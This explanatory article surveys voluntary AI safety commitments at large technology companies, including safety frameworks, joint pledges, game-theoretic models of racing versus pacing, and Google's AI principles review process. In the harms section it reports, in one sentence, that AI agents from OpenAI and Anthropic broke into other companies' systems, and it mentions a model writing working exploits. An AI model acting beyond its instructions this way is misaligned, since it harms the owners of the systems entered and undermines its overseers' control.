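# Voluntary AI principles, safety teams and safety pledges at large technology companies

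## What technology companies promise about AI safety

Since the late 2010s, large technology companies have made public promises about the safety of their artificial intelligence (AI). They publish principles, employ safety teams, write down what they will do if a model proves dangerous, sign pledges with governments, and ask for regulation. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the companies to make or keep. Some governments have begun to make some of these practices legal duties, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that most were still voluntary.

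### The companies

Eight companies matter most here. Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were already very large before the current wave of AI, and they still earn money from advertising, software, shopping or cloud computing. Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train their models, and releases its own models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion.

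OpenAI and Anthropic began as small laboratories and have unusual legal structures, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they thought this would keep profit incentives out. They later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and since October 2025 the nonprofit has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Five trustees with no financial stake in it can appoint a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, but continued to claim it in court for about a year.

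A company's legal form affects whether its directors may put safety ahead of shareholders. Its income from products other than AI models probably matters as much. Google can delay a model for six months and still sell advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except their models.

### Five kinds of effort

A company's AI ethics principles are a short public list of values and limits for its AI work. Google's 2018 list is a well-known early example.

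A safety team is a group of employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of their company's own AI. Anthropic has separate teams for alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside models), attacking its own models to find weaknesses, and safeguards against misuse. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

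A safety framework is a document in which a company defines dangerous capability levels and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. It applies to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time, and its core is the if-then commitment. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens security, limits use and adds live monitoring. OpenAI's framework has two such levels. OpenAI must put safeguards in place for a model at the "High" level, which could widen existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning it could open new routes, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. All eight companies had published a framework by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the contents differ considerably.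 Nvidia gives each model a risk score from one to five, while xAI bases its thresholds on scores from public tests.

A joint pledge is a set of voluntary commitments that several companies sign together, usually with a government. Companies signed one with the White House in 2023. Sixteen developers signed another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

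Finally, companies call for regulation: they ask lawmakers to impose limits on the whole industry, themselves included.

| Effort | Who writes it | Who inside the company must act | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics principles | Senior management | Product teams and internal reviewers | Criticism; the company can also rewrite the list |
| Safety team | Management, through budgets and appointments | The team, and the executives who receive its findings | Staff may protest or resign; management can still overrule or close the team |
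| Safety framework | Safety staff and management | Staff who test models, and executives who approve releases | Mostly an internal matter, though a few laws now add duties |
| Joint pledge | Companies and officials, by negotiation | Depends on the pledge; the 2026 accord involves engineers, an oversight team and a board committee | Embarrassment, and perhaps legislation later |
| Call for regulation | Executives and policy staff | Lobbyists; nobody who builds models | Little to break, though the company's lobbying can contradict it |

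A safety framework's effect depends heavily on who can block a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can override them, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide and must inform the board and the trustees, but the Future of Life Institute could not establish whether either body has a veto. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and xAI's framework names no oversight body. For the last three companies, outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether anyone could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

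The 2026 accord addresses this weakness. Its signatories agreed to put four layers of control on their models: technical monitoring, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines, beginning with an external auditor by the end of December 2026.

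### The harms, and who pays for them

These promises address three rather different kinds of harm, and a company can do well on one while neglecting another.

Ethics principles mostly concern products that treat people unfairly or invade their privacy. For example, a hiring tool might rank women below equally qualified men, or a chatbot might reveal personal data from its training material. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists fairness, privacy and transparency among the core properties of responsible AI.

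People can also misuse a capable model to attack others. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

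A model can also act outside its instructions even when no user is malicious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have broken into other companies' systems.

Safety frameworks focus on misuse and on models that act autonomously. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, so a strict framework is not evidence that a company's products are fair.

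In all three cases, much of the harm falls on someone other than the developer. The rejected job applicant may never learn why she was rejected, and the customer was the employer, not her. After a cyberattack, the victim pays for the repairs, the attacker takes most of the blame, and a court would have to divide any remaining responsibility among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, and the firm that ran it. When an agent disobeys its instructions, the developer probably bears a larger share of the harm, since few customers want a disobedient agent, but the owner of the system it broke into did not choose the risk. The developer's losses are also limited in the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

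Lawsuits shift some of the cost of harm from AI back to its developers. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. How much of the cost developers will bear is uncertain because courts have not yet settled how existing liability law applies to AI.

A company that pays for only part of the harm its product causes can lose money on safety testing that benefits society overall. Suppose two more months of testing would prevent harm with an expected cost of $300 million, of which the company would have to pay $50 million. The delay would cost the company $100 million in lost sales. The testing would have a net benefit of $200 million across everyone affected, but the company would lose $50 million, so it would skip the testing if it cared only about profit.

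If the company had no competitors, most customers would wait because they would have nowhere else to go, and the delay would cost the company perhaps $20 million. The company would then find the testing worthwhile, even if it were just as indifferent to other people's losses. Competition makes caution more expensive, and no company can fix that part of the problem by thinking harder about its own values.

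### The collective action problem

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Suppose all the shops on a street close on Sundays. One starts to open and takes customers from the rest, so the others open too, to win them back. Soon every shop is open seven days a week, the street sells about as much as it did in six, and every shopkeeper has lost a day of rest. They would all be better off if every shop closed on Sundays, but a shop that closes alone loses trade to its neighbours.

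Racing, which means developing at full speed whatever the risk, is the AI companies' equivalent of Sunday opening. The alternative is pacing, which means holding development to what safety work can support. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries, since governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. Unilateral restraint, where one company slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals are free not to, is like a single shop closing on Sundays. A common rule that binds every competing company at once is like a Sunday closing law.

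An AI race also hurts people who never took part in it, whereas tired shopkeepers mostly hurt themselves. An agreement that suits all the companies could therefore still leave the public with too much risk.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute observes that each offer depends on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. Anthropic's safety framework requires the board and the trustees to explicitly approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose a greater risk.

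Some safety measures pay for themselves, because business customers do not want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Companies have reason to adopt these measures without promising to. The collective action problem concerns the measures that cost a company more than they earn while its rivals go without them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A company may benefit from looking careful even if it isn't, so outsiders need a way to judge its promises. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. For example, a shop's window notice about the value of rest is cheap talk, but closing on a busy Sunday is a costly signal because the shop loses sales.

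*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of advanced AI, calls a commitment credible when the other side believes that the promiser will keep it. The paper discusses costly signals as one way to earn that belief, and a stronger way, the foreclosure guarantee, which is an act that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Both ideas apply reasonably well to companies. Holding back a finished model is a costly signal because the company loses sales, whereas publishing a page of principles costs almost nothing. Giving an outside auditor the power to publish its findings without permission comes closer to foreclosure, because the company can no longer hide a breach.

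It is hard to judge from outside how much a company's safety commitments cost it. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in 2026 when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Losing the contract looked expensive, but the refusal may also have attracted customers and recruits.

Costly signals also have a more basic limit. They are evidence that a company is sincere, but its sincerity does not by itself make racing less attractive to its rivals, who may still take its customers while it holds back.

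Any voluntary effort therefore has three possible outcomes. It may change what is in rivals' interest to do, for example by making a safety method cheap enough for all of them to adopt, or by making a common rule easier to introduce. It may change only the company that makes it, which could still prevent some harm. Or it may add a document to the release without changing the model or the release date.

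*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the 2023 pledges and found that the high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Signing early may have made those companies more careful, but it seems at least as likely that the more careful companies signed first. In that case, a high score is weak evidence of the pledge's effect.

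Broken or weakened promises are somewhat easier to interpret, because they show what a company does once a commitment becomes hard to keep. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels, and that some cited the conduct of competitors. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This is a reason for caution about the institute's grades, but it matters less for the retreat itself, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' documents.

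## Why one company's restraint may not make AI safer

Some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges pointed to their competitors, an excuse that is convenient but has a serious theory behind it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) set out that theory well before the pledges existed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so people inside the industry were explaining why its good intentions might fail.

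### Weak incentives, and a race on top of them

In most industries, outside pressure makes products safer. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts make sellers pay for the harm they cause, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues thought all these pressures were weaker for AI.

Customers have trouble telling a safe model from a dangerous one, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor way to learn about failures that nobody can undo. The developer may not know either, and a company that is wrongly confident in its model will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Courts struggle with harms such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, because no victim can trace the loss to one company. Regulators need technical knowledge that they mostly lack, and a company that dislikes one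 country's rules can move to another. The point about regulation is the most dated, because there was almost no law aimed at AI in 2019 and now there is some.

Competition weakens these incentives further. When the first company to finish gains the most, a company that cuts its testing to move faster pushes its rivals to do the same. If they all cut testing by the same amount, they finish in the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

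Drug companies also gain from being first, yet this kind of race is not the norm in their industry. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers have together kept safety above a minimum level in older industries. They also acknowledge that their argument depends on being first bringing a real advantage. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and sometimes does better than the leader.

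Some collective action problems among companies can benefit the public. In a price war, every seller would prefer that all of them kept prices high, and customers benefit because the sellers can't manage it. This is why competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion. Askell and colleagues want companies to cooperate on a minimum level of safety while still competing over everything else.

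They list five things that make such cooperation more likely:

- High trust: a company thinks its rivals will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't.
- Low advantage: it gains little by cheating while its rivals cooperate.
- Shared downside: it loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. The promise is an attempt to give developers less reason to cut corners, because a company that can join the winner has less to lose by coming second.

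A company that visibly trusts its rivals gives them a reason to trust it back, so trust can build up or collapse. Repeated dealings help, since a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But goodwill among competitors may need outside support. Askell and colleagues compare two American industry self-regulation schemes, one for nuclear power stations and one for chemical plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme more successful, and a likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

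### A race worked out in numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) presents a game that shows how the five factors interact. Two players each run a company. In every round, each player chooses Safe development, which moves the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half.

The unsafe choice also earns more points immediately. Two safe companies earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a 100-point prize, which the two split if they are tied.

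The winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, p. If the maximum risk is 60%, a company that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game, point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the loser never faces this risk. It keeps its small earnings however often it chose Unsafe.

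Suppose, to keep the sums short, that each company must choose one policy for the whole race, and that the race lasts nine rounds.

- Two safe companies each earn 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, which makes 59. They face no risk.
- An unsafe company against a safe one earns 21.6 from the rounds and the whole prize. It keeps this 121.6 with probability 1 − p, so it expects 121.6(1 − p).
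- Two unsafe companies each earn 18 and half the prize. Each expects 68(1 − p).
- A safe company against an unsafe one earns 5.4 and no prize.

An outcome is stable if neither company can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual safety is stable when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.515. Mutual racing is stable when 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p must be no more than 0.921. Only racing is stable when p is below 0.515, and only safety is stable when p is above 0.921. Between those values both are stable, and the companies could settle into either.

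| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Stable outcomes | Racing | Racing or safety | Racing (barely) or safety |
| Trust needed before safety pays | No amount is enough | 68% | 3% |

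The bottom row shows how likely a company must think its rival is to be safe before safety becomes its own better choice. At a maximum risk of 60%, a company that gives its rival a 50% chance of being safe expects 32.2 points from safety and 37.9 from racing, so it races. If it puts that chance at 80%, it expects 48.3 from safety and 44.4 from racing, so it chooses safety.

When the maximum risk is below about 13%, two companies earn more if both race than if both act safely. They therefore have no collective action problem and would not want a rule that slowed them both down, though people outside the game who could be hurt by a setback would.

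The two-policy version favours safety more than a real race would, because companies can't change course midway. If one could, it could play Safe for eight rounds and Unsafe for one. Against a rival that never responded, at a maximum risk of 60%, it would win the whole prize with only a 7% chance of a setback and expect about 103 points. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also analysed strategies that copy the rival's last move. With these strategies included, the equilibria at maximum risks of 10% and 60% both begin with Unsafe, and starting safe and then copying is the sole equilibrium only at 90%. Mutual safety in the middle range of risk looks fragile unless each company can quickly see what the other is doing.

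### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Each played one race against another person, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but participants did not. The researchers had also expected people with a taste for gambling to choose Unsafe more often, and found no such link. Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk, including 90%, where two safe players would have earned nearly nine times as much as two unsafe ones. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about how. A figure caption reports less unsafe play at 10%, whereas the test statistics and the discussion indicate more unsafe play.

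In the simpler version of the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind in the race also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, and players who opened with Unsafe tended to stick with it.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The link with the rival's last move was weaker in another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link with being behind depended on which other factors the analysis included. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. The results are modest evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, but almost no evidence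 about how a company with lawyers, investors and a board would behave.

### When a promise can change a rival's choice

Nobody in the experiment could make a promise, but the payoffs suggest that one could work in the middle range. If it lifts the rival's trust above the threshold, it can move both companies from racing to safety without a penalty, a law or any change in the payoffs. In the low range, trust doesn't help. At a maximum risk of 10%, a company that is certain of its rival's restraint still expects 109.4 points from racing and 59 from safety.

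This is an inference from a simple game, and the hardest step is deciding which range of risk the AI companies are in. In the game, only the risk to the company itself matters. Much of the harm from AI falls on other people, so a technology could be extremely dangerous to the world while its developers are still in the low range, where promises have no effect.

A company that keeps a promise nobody believes is worse off than one that makes no promise. At 60%, its earnings fall from 27.2 to 5.4, while those of its racing rival rise from 27.2 to 48.6. So a company needs to back its promise with a sacrifice that a less sincere company would not make. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal.

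Tying hands means arranging to face a penalty later if the company breaks its promise, for example by announcing a specific limit so publicly that breaking it would get the chief executive fired. Sunk costs are those a company bears at the start and can't recover, such as the sales it loses by holding back a finished model. Instalment costs continue for as long as the promise does. For example, a company that lets an external evaluator work inside it has to supply staff time and access every year. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can earn them back through what it does later. Research into how models work internally might be one, since it is expensive now and could make the products more reliable.

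A sunk cost shows that a company was serious when it paid, but once the money is spent, racing is as attractive as before. Tied hands and instalment costs are more relevant to what the company will do next year.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In the experiment, a safe player escapes the risk entirely, whereas a real catastrophe would also affect companies that had been careful. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising companies that share one risk of disaster. Calls from Anthropic's chief executive and others in September 2026 to pace frontier development prompted the study.

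In the model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a steady speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends all their profits. This hazard can grow as the more capable company moves further past the threshold.

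In this model, danger therefore depends only on whichever company is ahead. If a company slows down while it is behind or level with a competitor that keeps racing, the frontier advances as fast as before and a disaster is just as likely.

Whether the companies will pace together depends on what they give up. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both stay on the threshold, it grows at g(α − β). The growth that each loses by pacing is the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), and what it gains is freedom from the hazard. So pacing is worthwhile when

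effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is a constant rate that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold onwards. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard is equal to it.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cut-off is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, above the cut-off, and pacing is clearly better for both companies. At the discount rate they use, a company's future profits are worth 0.4 per unit of current profit if both pace, and about 0.345 if both race.

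But when a company slows down alone, its growth falls by (1 − g)α, and nothing offsets that loss because its rival's capability keeps growing at full speed. In the example, the loss is 1, more than the hazard of 0.9. Even a company with a small lead, which could lower the danger by slowing, would rather race against a rival that always races.

The two cut-offs create three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is stable and the companies can't sustain permanent pacing.
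- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and expectations decide which one happens.
- If it is above 1, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

This is the same pattern as in the experiment's payoffs, although here both companies share the danger. Greater danger, more patience and faster progress on safety all make restraint easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard were a constant 0.9, the cut-offs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the companies would move into the region where pacing is stable and racing isn't. Safety research that any company can use would therefore reduce the danger directly and also reduce what every company gives up by waiting. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the gap, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost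 as fast as capability. And if capability is already far past the threshold, the leading company keeps racing even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Pacing also depends on each company noticing when the other starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that develop models internally and reveal them only when they deploy them, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead before its rival can respond. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, pacing is worth 0.4, while cheating is worth about 0.345 if the rival sees it at once and nearly 0.417 if the rival never sees it. With these numbers, pacing holds only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 time units, where one unit is the time a racing company takes to advance its capability by one. Pacing holds at any delay if the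 hazard is very high, and fails even with perfect visibility if the hazard is very low.

A promise about released models does little if companies are racing with unreleased ones. The theoretical model assumes that both companies can see exactly where the safety threshold is, which real companies cannot. They would have to agree on how much capability current safety methods can handle, and a company that sincerely gave a higher estimate would look to its rival just like one that was cheating.

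### Three companies and a prize for speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes instead that each company adds its own share to the total risk. A company in his model can therefore always remove some danger by itself, and Gan asks whether it would want to slow down to do so.

He models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each spend 5% of their computing power on safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also means spending longer with existing models.

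Gan's central calculation compares the benefits and costs of delay. Suppose that if all N companies arrived a month later, the total hazard over the period would fall by V. If only one of them delays, the hazard falls by V/N. The delaying company pays two costs. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it the discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leadership. That loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves a company's odds and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company accepts the delay only if

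V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that the month must clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The Nr term is 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so the hazard falls by the full V, no company's odds of winning change, and the only loss is the 0.25% from waiting. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would if they decided together.

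| What the companies do | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One nearly stops, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, with the safety share raised from 5% to 25% | 75% each | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

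These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% and the racing time of 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based both figures on its own judgment. He then chose κ so that racing companies would spend the 50% on research that he had assumed, so the model can't be used to measure how strong the real contest is. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no value of κ supports the assumed race. The comparison between the rows is more informative than any single number, but it also depends on the scenario.

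Of all the results in these models, the second row most directly shows whether one company's restraint helps. It helps quite a lot, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but that is only 27% of the reduction if the same restraint bound all three companies. Milder restraint by one company achieves a similar fraction. If one company cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

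Most of this benefit comes from the restrained company itself. Even if its rivals had not slowed down at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, because Gan divides the hazard equally among the companies and one of the three sources of danger had almost disappeared. If danger depends only on the leader, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the same restraint could achieve nothing. Their assumption seems closer to the truth if the main worry is what the most capable system can do, while Gan's seems closer if every company could lose control of its own system.

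In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to their other gains and speeding up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, which is another reason not to give much weight to the fall from 50% to 35%.

More competitors make the race harder to stop. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. He also finds that the race would slow without a rule if every company published its capability research immediately, because no company could then get ahead by rushing. Real companies would withhold some findings or release them late, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published, so this idea is more useful for explaining the race than as a policy.

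Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because the hurdle does not depend on whether an auditor has checked a company's controls, and a month's head start is worth just as much to an audited company as to an unaudited one.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous. Gan models this by having every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, which lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster, using 75% of their computing power for research instead of 50%. If audits instead make safety research more productive, extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. A common rule with the same 25% safety share would lower the risk to about 4%. The model doesn't include auditing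 itself, so it can't show whether the accord's audits would raise the share of computing power used for safety by that much, or at all.

### If waiting buys no safety

Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger makes companies more willing to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the threat of a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race. His model has two "sovereign agents", which are closer to countries than to companies, but the argument would apply to any two rivals in the same position.

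Suppose that advanced AI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability q, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. The player who deploys first can expect qV − (1 − q)D − I. The player who waits can expect −(1 − q)D, because the catastrophe harms everybody. The D term is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is better for a player whenever qV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

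For example, let q be 0.8, I be 10 and D be 400. A player deploys as soon as V passes 12.5. A player with no rival could avoid the damage by not deploying, so it would wait until V reached 112.5, where the expected gains cover the expected damage. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy even though they expect it to hurt them. At a V of 100, a player who deploys expects to lose 10, but deploys anyway because a player who waits expects to lose 80. Doubling D widens the region, because it raises the upper limit to 212.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5.

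Tan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan make different assumptions about what happens when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. His comparison leaves out the case where both players wait and the technology becomes safer. Fudenberg and Koh include that case. In their model, if one company paces, its rival may pace too, and the hazard then disappears. In Gan's model, restraint removes one company's share of the hazard even if no other company follows. When holding back lowers the chance of disaster, D no longer cancels out, so a larger catastrophe becomes a stronger reason for caution.

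Tan defends his assumption by saying that he is describing the end of a race already under way, when a player can assume that its rival will accelerate. He contrasts his model with earlier work in which the players choose before the race begins, and in which restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. His result is therefore less general than it looks. It applies to companies that have already stopped expecting restraint from each other, and it doesn't show that companies must reach that point.

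Tan also shows how a sincere concern for safety can make matters worse. Suppose each player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Each then has an extra reason to deploy first, which is to prevent the more dangerous system from arriving. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals the loss from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference in safety. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and D is 400, the premium adds 40 to the value of deploying first. In this example, that is enough to justify deploying an AI with no commercial value. Both players can believe that their own AI is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong. Anthropic limits this kind of reasoning by requiring its board and trustees to approve any decision based largely on the greater danger of competitors' models, though they may share the belief.

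## Published AI ethics principles and their effect on decisions

The race models treat each company as a single player, but in a real company thousands of people decide what to build, whom to sell it to and when to release it. Ethics principles should guide those decisions, and they have an effect only if somebody decides differently because of them. Google published its principles in 2018 and rewrote them in 2025, so its record covers both which decisions the principles influenced and what happened when they became inconvenient.

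### Google's 2018 principles

Google published its AI principles after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published the principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

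Google set out seven objectives, among them avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety, protecting privacy and being "accountable to people". It also named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

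The four exclusions left Google room for interpretation. Under the first, it could pursue a harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause was firmer, but it depended on a technology's "principal purpose". Software that analyses drone footage can help an air force choose targets, yet its maker could argue that its principal purpose is analysis, so it is unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Project Maven. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

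Project Maven is good evidence that employees can change a company's decision, at least when thousands of them object and some are ready to leave. It provides little evidence about whether published principles affect decisions, because Google had not yet published any when it decided not to renew the contract.

### From the text to a product

An engineer can't act on "avoid unfair bias" without knowing which bias to measure and how much of it is acceptable. Somebody has to turn the principle into a usable standard, send the right projects to reviewers, reach a decision and enforce it when colleagues want to launch.

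Six months after publishing the principles, Google described three groups that did this work. A "responsible innovation" team, which included social scientists, ethicists and lawyers, made the initial assessments. Senior experts gave technical advice. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how the company reviews a case. A team asks for advice, or the reviewers pick a project from new papers and product ideas. They work out which principles apply, estimate the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and consult specialists in subjects such as privacy and security. They also look at how Google handled similar cases, and each new decision can become a precedent. The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the project, and they recommend changes, such as tests for bias. The executive council makes decisions that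 could affect several products.

Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects passed. Reviewers changed some, including research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading by computer), for which Google spelled out the benefits for disabled people and the limits of the model. Google held back a few products. In the best-known case, it delayed selling a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software.

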